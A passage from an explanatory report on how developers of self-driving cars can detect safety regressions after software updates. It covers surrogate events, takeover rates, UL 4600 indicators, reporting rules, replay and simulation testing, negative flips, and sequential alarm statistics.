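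Outside events can also greatly inflate the count. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The traffic lights had gone out, but anyone comparing that week's stops with the previous week's could have blamed the newest software.

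### Extrapolating from near misses to crashes

Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics that estimates how often something more extreme than the usual observations will occur, such as a flood higher than any on record. For road safety, the analyst records the lowest TTC in each encounter and treats a crash as an encounter whose TTC reaches zero. The analyst then takes only the encounters below some threshold d and fits a curve, called a generalised Pareto distribution, to how they thin out towards zero. The estimated chance that one of these encounters is a crash is

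R = (1 + ξd/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ describes the spread of the values below the threshold and ξ the shape of the tail. (If ξ is negative and the bracket falls to zero or below, the estimated chance is zero.) Take a threshold of 1 second, with σ = 0.3 and ξ = −0.2. Then R = (1/3)⁵, or 1 in 243, and 1,000 such encounters imply about four crashes.

R is very sensitive to the tail's shape parameter, ξ. It is 1 in 102 when ξ = −0.15 and 1 in 1,296 when ξ = −0.25. Choosing the threshold subjectively can also bias the estimate, according to *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation in peak over threshold* (2025).

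In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) checked the method against real crashes at five junctions in Leeds. They simulated five hours of traffic at each junction, using driver models trained on recordings of real traffic, and extrapolated crash rates from the simulated near misses. When they fitted each hour separately and averaged the results, all five predictions fell within the 95% intervals for the real crash rates. When they pooled the five hours, three did. None of the five predictions from a conventional rule-based simulator, which they had not calibrated to these junctions, fell within the intervals.

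This is weaker support than it sounds, because the junctions had only one to eight crashes each in three years, which makes the intervals very wide. A junction with one crash a year has an interval from 0.21 to 2.92. Guessing 1.5 crashes a year for every junction would also have scored five out of five. The paper's printed formula also leaves out the number of encounters below the threshold. R is the chance of a crash per such encounter, so the expected number of crashes should be R multiplied by that number. Leaving it out would make the predictions too low wherever an hour contained many close encounters.

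The study shows why analysts extrapolate from simulated near misses instead of counting simulated crashes. At one junction with 2.67 real crashes a year, the learned driver models crashed at a rate of 47,304 a year. Their training data contained plenty of near misses but hardly any crashes.

*Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) applied extreme value theory to recordings from Waymo's sensors. There were no crashes in the study area to check its model against, and the model predicted too many of the most severe near misses, which are the ones it has to extrapolate from.

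The more serious problem for detecting regressions is that the method treats a crash as a more extreme near miss. This assumption is reasonable when a car detects the hazard and brakes a little late, but not when it fails to detect one pedestrian in 100 and stops comfortably for the other 99. The logged near misses then involve only pedestrians the car detected, so no curve fitted to them can predict what happens to the one it didn't detect.

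### What takeovers count

For years the most widely quoted surrogate was the takeover, or disengagement, in which a test driver takes control from the software. Waymo's *Accelerating the pace of learning* reported that its safety-related takeovers in California fell from 0.8 per thousand miles in 2015 to 0.2 in 2016. The count fell from 341 to 124 even though the cars drove 50% further, a drop too large to be explained by chance. Waymo had sensible reasons to cite the measure. It said almost all the driving was on complex urban and suburban streets, so the cars had not simply moved to empty roads, and its engineers could turn each takeover into hundreds of simulated variations to train on.

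The difficulty is that a takeover rate describes the driver as well as the software:

takeovers = dangerous errors × share the driver catches + unnecessary takeovers

Suppose the software makes ten dangerous errors in 10,000 miles. A wary driver catches nine of them and takes over another 11 times unnecessarily, for a total of 20 takeovers. A year later, the software still makes ten dangerous errors over the same distance, but the driver has come to trust it, catches only six and takes over unnecessarily four times. Takeovers have halved to ten, while uncaught errors have risen from one to four.

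Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, expect software improvements to have this effect on drivers. They say that using takeovers per mile to measure safety is wrong and potentially dangerous, partly because it gives companies a reason to reduce takeovers instead of danger. They still found the trend in 51 months of Waymo's data useful for planning tests. The takeover rate is most informative when the same trained drivers cover the same routes under the same instructions, ideally without knowing which software version is running.

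Crowd-sourced data on Tesla's supervised system lack most of those controls. Volunteers log their miles and takeovers by software version on public trackers, and mark the takeovers they consider critical. If they logged one critical takeover every 500 miles, detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 9,000 miles on each version, and detecting a 20% rise would take 170,000. So a tracker could reveal a severe regression within days, long before crashes could. But enthusiasts often install a release first, they choose where to use it, and one driver who passes the same awkward junction every morning can supply a large share of the events. Comparing people who drove the same route on both versions gives much better evidence than comparing overall averages, but it still leaves out errors that drivers didn't notice.

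### Tying a count to a claim

None of these counts comes with a threshold for concern. UL 4600, a voluntary safety standard for autonomous products, addresses this with safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an indicator more strictly, as a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a specific claim in the safety case, the structured argument that the system is safe. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the developer has to revise the argument or the car.

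For example, *Automated Vehicle Safety Update* (Koopman, 2021) divides the claim that a system avoids pedestrians into smaller claims, including that it detects them. A developer could set a threshold for the detection claim, such as the system missing no more than 0.2% of pedestrians in a human audit. An update that raised the share missed from 0.1% to 0.3% would then falsify the claim before anyone was hurt. Smooth cornering would count as an indicator only if the safety case depended on it.

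Some indicators make sense only for the whole fleet. If the safety case allows one incident of some kind per 100 million kilometres, a fleet with exactly that rate has a 63% chance of at least one incident over that distance, so a single incident is not surprising. The chance of three or more is 8%.

According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024), UL 4600 requires developers to use leading indicators, which give warning, as well as lagging ones, such as crashes. Developers must also record which configuration of the system produced each measurement, which is necessary for comparing versions, and reconsider the indicators when they update the software. The standard strongly recommends comparing what the leading indicators predicted with what the lagging ones later showed, which means checking the ratio of events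 to crashes repeatedly for as long as the fleet drives. For perception, an early version of the standard required measuring at least the rates of missed objects and false detections, according to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021).

An indicator can stay within its threshold while the claim it supports is false. With a threshold of 0.5%, misses could triple from 0.1% to 0.3% without a violation. If the developer measured misses using the car's own log, the indicator would never exceed its threshold. Ratiu and colleagues propose monitoring the indicators, for instance by flagging any loss that occurs without a prior violation of a lower-level indicator. This is worth doing, but it gives a warning only after a loss has occurred.

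### What companies have to report

US federal rules don't require routine reports of near misses. NHTSA confirmed in a May 2026 notice that its Standing General Order requires reports only of crashes. Some of these reports are due within five days and others monthly. NHTSA can demand other data during an investigation, as it did from Waymo and Tesla.

California rules adopted on 28 April 2026 replace takeover reports with reports of system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Some provisions applied immediately and others take effect in stages. According to the department's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, the old system led companies to overreport routine takeovers that had nothing to do with safety.

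The California State Assembly gives the details:

| Event | What counts | Who reports |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | Speed falls by at least 3 m/s, with deceleration above 5 m/s² for at least half a second, where the limit is 35 mph or more | Testing permits only |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in an active lane and a person has to retrieve or drive it | Testing and deployment permits |
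| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction stops the system driving reliably | Testing and deployment permits |

Companies must also report total miles, so the state can calculate rates. But the hard-braking rule leaves out commercial rides under a deployment permit, such as Waymo's, and many city streets with lower speed limits. A hard-braking report has to name the type of object "perceived" to have triggered the braking, so it can't include a pedestrian the car never perceived. A stop doesn't count as an immobilisation if a remote assistant's advice gets the car moving again. The rules don't cover Tesla's supervised system, because the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* limits them to automation levels 3 to 5, and a system that needs constant supervision is level 2.

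Police in California can also issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The start date for this power is 1 July 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. The company has 72 hours to pass the notice to the state, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The police don't have to send the state a copy, so the state relies on the company to forward notices about its own cars.

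The United Nations adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. It requires continuous monitoring and reporting once vehicles are in service, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Draft guidance summarised on GlobalAutoRegs includes reporting templates and thresholds for "critical occurrences". UN vehicle regulations usually take effect at least six months after adoption, so this one probably doesn't bind any manufacturers yet.

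Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for monitoring vehicles in use but leaves much of the detail to later regulations. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting* is a research proposal without legal force. Under it, operators would collect the data and manufacturers would calculate the safety performance indicators. The regulator would then compare the results with conventional driving and with the system's own past performance.

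## Comparing a new version with the old one

To tell whether an update has done harm, the developer has to compare the new version directly with the old one in situations as alike as possible, because thresholds alone aren't enough. Before release, it can run both versions on recordings, in simulation or side by side on the same car. After release, it can leave some cars on the old version and compare the two groups on the road.

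### Replaying recorded drives

The simplest comparison is to feed the same recorded sensor data to both versions, which researchers call open-loop testing. The weather, traffic and season are identical, so any difference in what the versions detect or plan comes from the software. This is the best way to compare detection rates, as long as neither version produced the labels.

Replay is a weaker test of driving because recorded traffic can't react and the tested version's plans don't move the car. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) describes a "snowball effect", in which a deviation that hardly matters over four seconds of replay leads to a missed green light and then to larger failures on a full route. Replay scores also penalise aggressive driving too little, so an update could make a car more aggressive without lowering its score much.

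The same paper cites Waymo research that found a regular relationship between replay error and failures in simulated driving within one family of network designs, but reports that this relationship does not hold across designs. A better replay score is therefore stronger evidence of improvement when the developer has retrained a network than when the developer has redesigned one.

### Closed-loop simulation

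In closed-loop simulation, the software's decisions move the simulated car, so its mistakes affect the rest of the drive. But if the other vehicles still follow their recorded paths, they may hit the simulated car when it isn't where the recorded car was. When *AETHER* (2026) tested four planners this way, 39 to 47% of the drives ended in a collision, and most of the collisions were not the planner's fault. Letting the other vehicles react cut the collisions that weren't the planner's fault from 195 to 9 in 656 paired drives. The number that were the planner's fault did not change significantly.

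The four planners ranked in the same order with both kinds of traffic, so replayed traffic is still useful for a rough comparison. But if a new version slows down earlier than the old one, replayed cars will hit it from behind more often, and the developer may reject an improvement. How realistic reactive traffic is depends on how well its drivers are modelled. Replacing a few vehicles with ones that followed a simple car-following rule changed the outcome of about half the drives and inflated the score. The study did not test whether its reactive traffic behaves like real drivers.

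Simulated images and sensor readings also differ from real ones. In a survey of practitioners, *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), about half of the follow-up responses warned that simulation may not fully capture conditions such as changing light and sensor noise. Such a flaw does little damage to a comparison if it affects both versions equally, but it can mislead if it affects only one, for instance if the new network relies on a texture that the simulator draws badly. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a review of 235 studies, concludes that reducing a discrepancy doesn't by itself make test results credible, and that the central problem is to establish which discrepancies can change a test's conclusion. One useful check is to rebuild some real drives in the simulator and see whether the old version behaves as it did on the road.

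Two versions can also score differently by chance. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* reports that the same model's driving score in the CARLA simulator can vary by about 5 points between runs with different random seeds, so a three-point gain in a single run may not be a real improvement. Comparing repeated runs of the old version shows how large a difference chance alone produces.

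### Fixed scenario suites

A scenario suite is a fixed set of situations, each with a pass mark, that every version has to drive. Past failures are obvious candidates for inclusion. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) describes how to turn one failure into a family of variations with the same cause. After an update, engineers rerun the family to see whether the fault persists, weakens or disappears. For Waymo's school-bus fault, such a family might vary the number of lanes, the position of the bus and the presence of other priority vehicles.

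Large test suites take a long time to run. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (2026) describes 224 test cases for adaptive cruise control and lane keeping that take 59 hours to simulate. Five updates to those two functions produced 11 new combinations of software, so running every case on each combination in sequence would take 27 days. Running only the hardest cases would save time but could miss failures in easier ones. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested eight open autopilots and found that for most of them, passing the hardest cases did not mean passing the rest.

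A suite also covers only the situations someone thought to include. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, propose adding simulated everyday traffic in which dangerous events are much more common than in reality, then weighting the results to correct for this. If a sudden cut-in happens on one real drive in 10,000 but on one simulated drive in ten, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) instead presents a method that searches for situations where the two versions behave differently. For example, the method might take a scene with a pedestrian, reduce the visibility, and look for cases where only one version responds correctly.

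A test suite is no longer a valid test once the developer trains against it. Choosing versions by their scores can have the same effect, even if no scenario enters the training data. Suppose 20 candidate versions are equally good and each fails 100 scenarios on average. If their failures are unrelated, the counts vary by about 10, and the luckiest candidate fails only about 81. A developer who picks that candidate will record a 19% improvement, even though it is no better than the others.

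Training a planner directly on a score can make it drive worse. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) compared five planners before and after their developers optimised them for an open-loop score. Qwen-Drive improved on that score, but in simulation with reactive traffic its average score fell from 0.766 to 0.408 out of 1 and its collisions rose from 13 to 57. Two of the five planners improved in simulation as well.

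The developer can keep a second suite that nobody uses for training or for choosing between candidates, and replace its scenarios as engineers learn them. The developer can also test each version on pairs of familiar and altered scenes. *Fail2Drive* (2026) used such pairs in CARLA and found widespread overfitting and shortcut learning in seven recent driving models. If an update raises the score only on the familiar scenes, the system has probably overfitted to them.

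The software that runs and scores the tests has to stay the same too. Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, left a video model unchanged and fixed a fault in its scoring software. Accuracy moved by only 0.2 percentage points, but 11 of the 506 test results changed. A second revision changed 214 results. Correct answers fell from 228 to 226, but accuracy rose by 2.6 points because fewer tests gave a clear result. A developer should therefore rerun the old version with the current test software instead of reusing its stored scores.

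### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the candidate runs on a car's live sensor data while the old version drives. The developer records where the two versions' detections or plans differ, then works out which was right. This tests the candidate on current traffic, with the timing and hardware of a real car, without putting anyone at risk.

*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) compared shadow mode with isolated tests for upgrades to embodied agents, such as robots. Isolated tests completely missed one kind of fault, instability when an agent retried a failed action, which showed up only under live timing. But they caught every case where an agent had become worse at recovering from errors, so shadow mode supplements earlier tests rather than replacing them.

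Shadow mode has the same basic weakness as replay. The old version controls the car, so the candidate's decisions never affect what happens next. If the candidate would have pulled out a second earlier, the test can't show how the approaching driver would have responded.

The results of shadow mode also depend on the season. With a stopped school bus ahead, Waymo's old software would usually have waited while the August 2025 release planned to drive on, and shadow mode records such disagreements. But cars in a July trial would have encountered very few school buses. Replaying recordings from the spring term would have tested that release better, provided the replay covered planning as well as detection.

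### Negative flips

The developer should compare the two versions case by case, however it runs them. For example, the old version might fail 100 of 10,000 scenarios and the new one 90.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 9,840 | 60 |
| Old version fails | 70 | 30 |

The new version fixed 70 failures and introduced 60. The 60 new failures are negative flips, so the negative flip rate is 60 / 10,000, or 0.6%. The total number of failures fell by only ten, but two thirds of the new version's failures are ones the old version didn't have.

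McNemar's test asks whether the improvement could be chance. The 9,870 scenarios with the same result under both versions don't help to tell them apart, so the test uses only the flips. If the versions were equally good, each flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. With b negative flips and c positive ones, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 70)² / 130 = 0.77

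The test statistic would have to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the 5% level. A split at least as uneven as 60 to 70 happens by chance 43% of the time, so the difference is not significant. The versions may still differ, since the 95% interval runs from about 32 fewer failures to 12 more.

The same drop from 100 failures to 90 would have been much stronger evidence of improvement if the new version had fixed 12 failures and introduced two new ones, because chance would produce a split that uneven only 1.3% of the time. A developer who kept only the totals could not tell these two updates apart.

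The developer still needs to examine the 60 broken scenarios, because a regression in one slice may be cancelling out an improvement elsewhere. Suppose 18 of the 130 flips involve pedestrians at night, and the new version broke 16 of them. A split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 770 such tests. In the other scenarios, the new version fixed 68 failures and broke 44, which is a significant improvement (p = 0.03). The overall result of "no significant difference" would then hide two real changes, one of which endangers pedestrians. The suite's mix of scenarios also differs from the mix on the road, so the developer has to weight each slice by exposure and severity before deciding whether the trade is acceptable.

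Engineers also need to check that the broken scenarios are separate failures. Li, Sifakis and colleagues cite a suite of 330 generated scenarios in which 52 ended in accidents, but only four of those were distinct. The rest differed in objects that didn't affect the car's driving. McNemar's test assumes that each changed result is independent, so 16 copies of one failure would look like overwhelming evidence of a regression.

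Retraining can produce negative flips even when the design and training data stay the same. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting parameters. Both were 78.3% accurate, yet they disagreed on 10.4% of the images, so replacing one with the other would introduce errors on about 5.2% of the images. They then trained a new network to stay close to the old one, especially where the old one was right. In an experiment with a smaller network, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.4% to 2.4% and raised the error rate from 30.3% to 30.5%. A developer of self-driving systems could try the same approach, but would have to avoid preserving the old version's mistakes.

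It is hard to predict which cases a new version will break. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tested signals on several language-model updates, including the new model's confidence and how much its output had changed. No signal was best for every task or every update. If driving networks behave similarly, a developer can't safely rerun only the scenarios that look likely to break.

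### Keeping some cars on the old version

Tests before release miss whatever the recordings and simulators leave out, so the comparison has to continue on the road. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general text, recommends a limited release after shadow mode, and a full release only after the developer has tested its monitoring and its ability to roll back. A staged release creates a comparison group if the developer randomly selects cars within each city to get the new version and keeps the others on the old version for the same period. Both groups then experience the same weather, roadworks and school terms. Releasing the new version one city at a time loses this advantage, because the cities differ.

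Waymo's August 2025 release nearly coincided with the start of Austin's school year, and a comparison group could have helped separate their effects. Waymo linked 12 violations to the fault. If half the fleet had stayed on the old version, the fault would have caused about six. If the two versions were equally good, the chance that all six violations would involve updated cars would have been 1 in 64. The start of term could not have explained such a split, because it would have affected both groups. About half as many children would also have been exposed to the fault.

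The size of the first group involves a trade-off. The table shows how long it takes to detect a 20% rise in a surrogate event that is 1,000 times as common as Waymo's injury crashes, for a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week. The error rates are the same as in the earlier formula for comparing versions.

| Share of cars on the new version | Time needed | Miles driven on the new version |
|---|---|---|
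| 50% | 1.8 days | 510,000 |
| 10% | 4.9 days | 280,000 |

The smaller group takes almost three times as long but drives far fewer miles on a version that may be worse. Detecting even a doubling of injury crashes would take 13 weeks with half the fleet and 37 weeks with a tenth of it. A staged release can therefore compare the two versions well on common events, but it usually ends before it can compare them on crashes.

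### Alarms on a stream of events

Once a version is in general use, the developer needs a way to notice a lasting rise in a daily count. A CUSUM chart (short for "cumulative sum") adds up each day's excess over a reference value and never lets the total fall below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is the number of events on day t and k is the reference value. An alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold h.

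Suppose a fleet normally has 4 events a day and the developer regards 8 a day as harmful. For Poisson counts, the best reference value is the daily count that is equally likely under both rates:

k = (8 − 4) / ln(8 / 4) = 5.8

At the normal rate, the sum tends to fall by 1.8 a day, so it stays near zero. If the rate doubles, the sum rises by 2.2 a day on average and reaches a threshold of 15 after 15 / 2.2 = 6.8 days, or about a week. One possible week after a doubling looks like this:

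| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 7 | 9 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Sum | 1.2 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 8.8 | 11.0 | 14.2 | 16.4 |

No single day in this table is extreme. An alarm based on each day's count alone would need a threshold of 15 events to keep false alarms similarly rare, and it would take about two months to detect the doubling.

The threshold follows from how often the developer is willing to investigate a false alarm. At the normal rate, a sum started on any given day has a chance of at most e^(−0.7h) of ever reaching h. (The 0.7 is the solution θ of 4(e^θ − 1) = 5.8θ, so it changes with the baseline and the reference value.) By a 1971 result of the statistician Gary Lorden, which Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, also use, the average time between false alarms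 is then at least e^(0.7h) days. For one false alarm a year,

h = ln 365 / 0.7 = 8.4

This threshold would catch a doubling in about four days. A threshold of 15 allows a false alarm at most about once a century, which is stricter than necessary for a single chart.

The chart has two limits. If events rise from 4 a day to 5, the sum still tends to fall, so the alarm probably won't go off for a long time. If the fleet grows by half, the normal count rises to 6 a day and sets off the alarm even though the cars are no worse, so the developer has to adjust the baseline for exposure every day.

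### Checking every day

Running an ordinary significance test each morning and raising an alarm when p falls below 0.05 would cause too many false alarms. The 5% false-alarm rate applies only to a single test, at a sample size chosen in advance. If nothing has changed and the developer tests after each of ten equal batches of data, the chance of at least one false alarm is 19%. After 100 batches it is 37%, and it keeps rising. Podkopaev and Ramdas found the same problem in simulated data in which nothing changed. When they checked a standard bound with a 10% error rate once, its false-alarm rate stayed within 10%, but when they kept checking, the rate soon passed 10%.

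Betschinske and colleagues warn that extending a road test because the car hasn't passed yet gives an unsafe system another chance to pass by luck. Sequential tests avoid this by setting rules in advance for when to stop. At a 1% error rate, however, the researchers find that the best-known sequential test can require less driving than the shortest conventional test only if it is allowed to reject a good system about 92% of the time.

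A confidence sequence remains valid even if the developer checks the results continuously and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate at one planned sample size. A confidence sequence gives a new interval after every observation, with a 95% chance that *all* of them contain the true rate. Its intervals are wider as a result.

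One way to build such a sequence is to bet against a claim. For example, a developer might worry that a version claimed to miss at most 0.1% of pedestrians really misses 0.3%. The developer starts with a stake of 1 and checks a randomly chosen, labelled sample of pedestrians, multiplying the stake by 3 (0.3% / 0.1%) for each one the car missed and by 0.998 (99.7% / 99.9%) for each one it didn't. If the claim is true, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the version really misses 0.3%, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 2,300 pedestrians, about seven of whom the car missed. Making a similar bet against every possible miss rate, and keeping the rates whose stakes have never reached 20, gives a confidence sequence.

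Podkopaev and Ramdas raise an alarm when the lower end of the confidence sequence for the deployed system's error rate is above the error rate measured before deployment, plus a margin for uncertainty and a tolerance that the user chooses. The alarm therefore responds to harmful changes, not to every change. In one test, they distorted images of handwritten digits in several ways. Only shifting the digits sideways or up and down consistently pushed the classifier's errors past the tolerance, although a person would arguably find that the mildest distortion. With this method, a first snowfall that didn't affect detection would probably not cause an alarm. The method needs true labels, which can arrive late, so a developer could use labels from human audits. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that a related method detects larger harms sooner.

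Much of the recent work uses conformal martingales, which are running scores that tend to grow when new observations look unusual compared with earlier ones. The developer doesn't need to know the normal rate. If the alarm threshold is 100, the chance of ever having a false alarm is at most 1%, according to *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026). *WATCH* (2025) develops a weighted version for monitoring deployed AI. But Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that the standard methods' delay in detecting a change can grow in proportion to how long the system ran before it. Their new methods were much faster in simulations.

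All these guarantees depend on assumptions about the data, and real streams can violate them badly. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, attached a conformal martingale to forecasting systems for electricity, traffic, weather and similar data. On artificial data that met the assumptions, at most one run in 60 had a false alarm. On unaltered real data, all 135 runs raised an alarm, although the guarantee would have allowed false alarms in only about seven. Some of those alarms may have reflected real changes in the data, but all 60 runs also raised alarms when the researchers fed the full system artificial data with no change in it. The system's automatic response to the alarms also made its worst errors larger, so automatic rollbacks may carry a similar risk.

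Driving events also depend on each other. A week of fog, for example, can raise many counts at once. A developer should therefore test its alarms on past months in which the software didn't change and count how often they go off. It can also track how events split between cars on the old and new versions, instead of tracking the total. With half the fleet on each version, an event is equally likely to involve either group if the versions are equally good, whether or not there is fog. If the new version has doubled the rate, a bet on this split typically reaches 20 after about 53 events, which takes nine days in the example with 4 events a day.

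### Thousands of slices

With a threshold of 15, a single chart may give a false alarm once a century, but 1,000 charts, one for each slice, could give a false alarm every five weeks.

Raising the threshold solves this and adds surprisingly little delay, because the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold. Limiting 1,000 charts to one false alarm a year in total requires a threshold of ln(365,000) / 0.7 = 18.3 for each chart. Detecting a doubling then takes about eight days, compared with four for a single chart with the same yearly limit.

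That calculation uses 4 events a day for every slice, but most slices have far fewer. In a slice with a hundredth as many events, the same alarm would take more than two years, and the developer would have replaced the version many times by then. For such slices, the developer has to rely on replay, scenario suites and targeted audits.

False alarms also cost less if the first response is cheap, such as rerunning both versions on the recordings behind the alarm.

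### Slow decline over many releases

Comparing each version only with the previous one can miss a decline that happens in small steps. Suppose every monthly release misses 3% more pedestrians than the one before, starting from a miss rate of 0.1%. Detecting one such step would require testing each version on about 14 million labelled pedestrians, so every release would pass. After two years, the miss rate would have doubled. Comparing the latest version with the first would reveal this by testing each on about 17,000 pedestrians.

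Drug researchers call this kind of decline bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for diagnostic software. They allowed an update to be up to 5 percentage points worse on one measure if it was better on another. Each proposed update lost 2.5 points on one of two measures and gained 1.25 on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated between updates. Both measures declined under a policy that compared each update only with the last approved version. Policies that required each update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far limited the decline.

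In practice, the developer can keep one version unchanged as a reference and run it alongside each new candidate on the same recordings and scenarios. The reference doesn't have to drive on public roads. Running it on current recordings also helps distinguish a decline in the software from a change in the world. If both the reference and the latest version miss more pedestrians this winter than last, the conditions have probably become harder.

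A single reference isn't enough, though. In another of Feng and colleagues' simulations, the proposed versions first improved and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The policy that compared them only with the first version did worst, because almost any version was better than the first, and earlier gains were lost. The policy that compared them with the last approved version did best. A developer should therefore compare each candidate with the version now on the road, the frozen reference and the best version so far.

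New hardware eventually makes an old reference version unusable, because a network trained on one set of cameras may fail on another even if it drives well with the first. Before retiring the old version, the developer can fit both sets of cameras to a few cars, record the same roads with each, and test the old and new reference versions on recordings from their own cameras. Without this comparison, the developer would have to restart the running total of small losses at zero.
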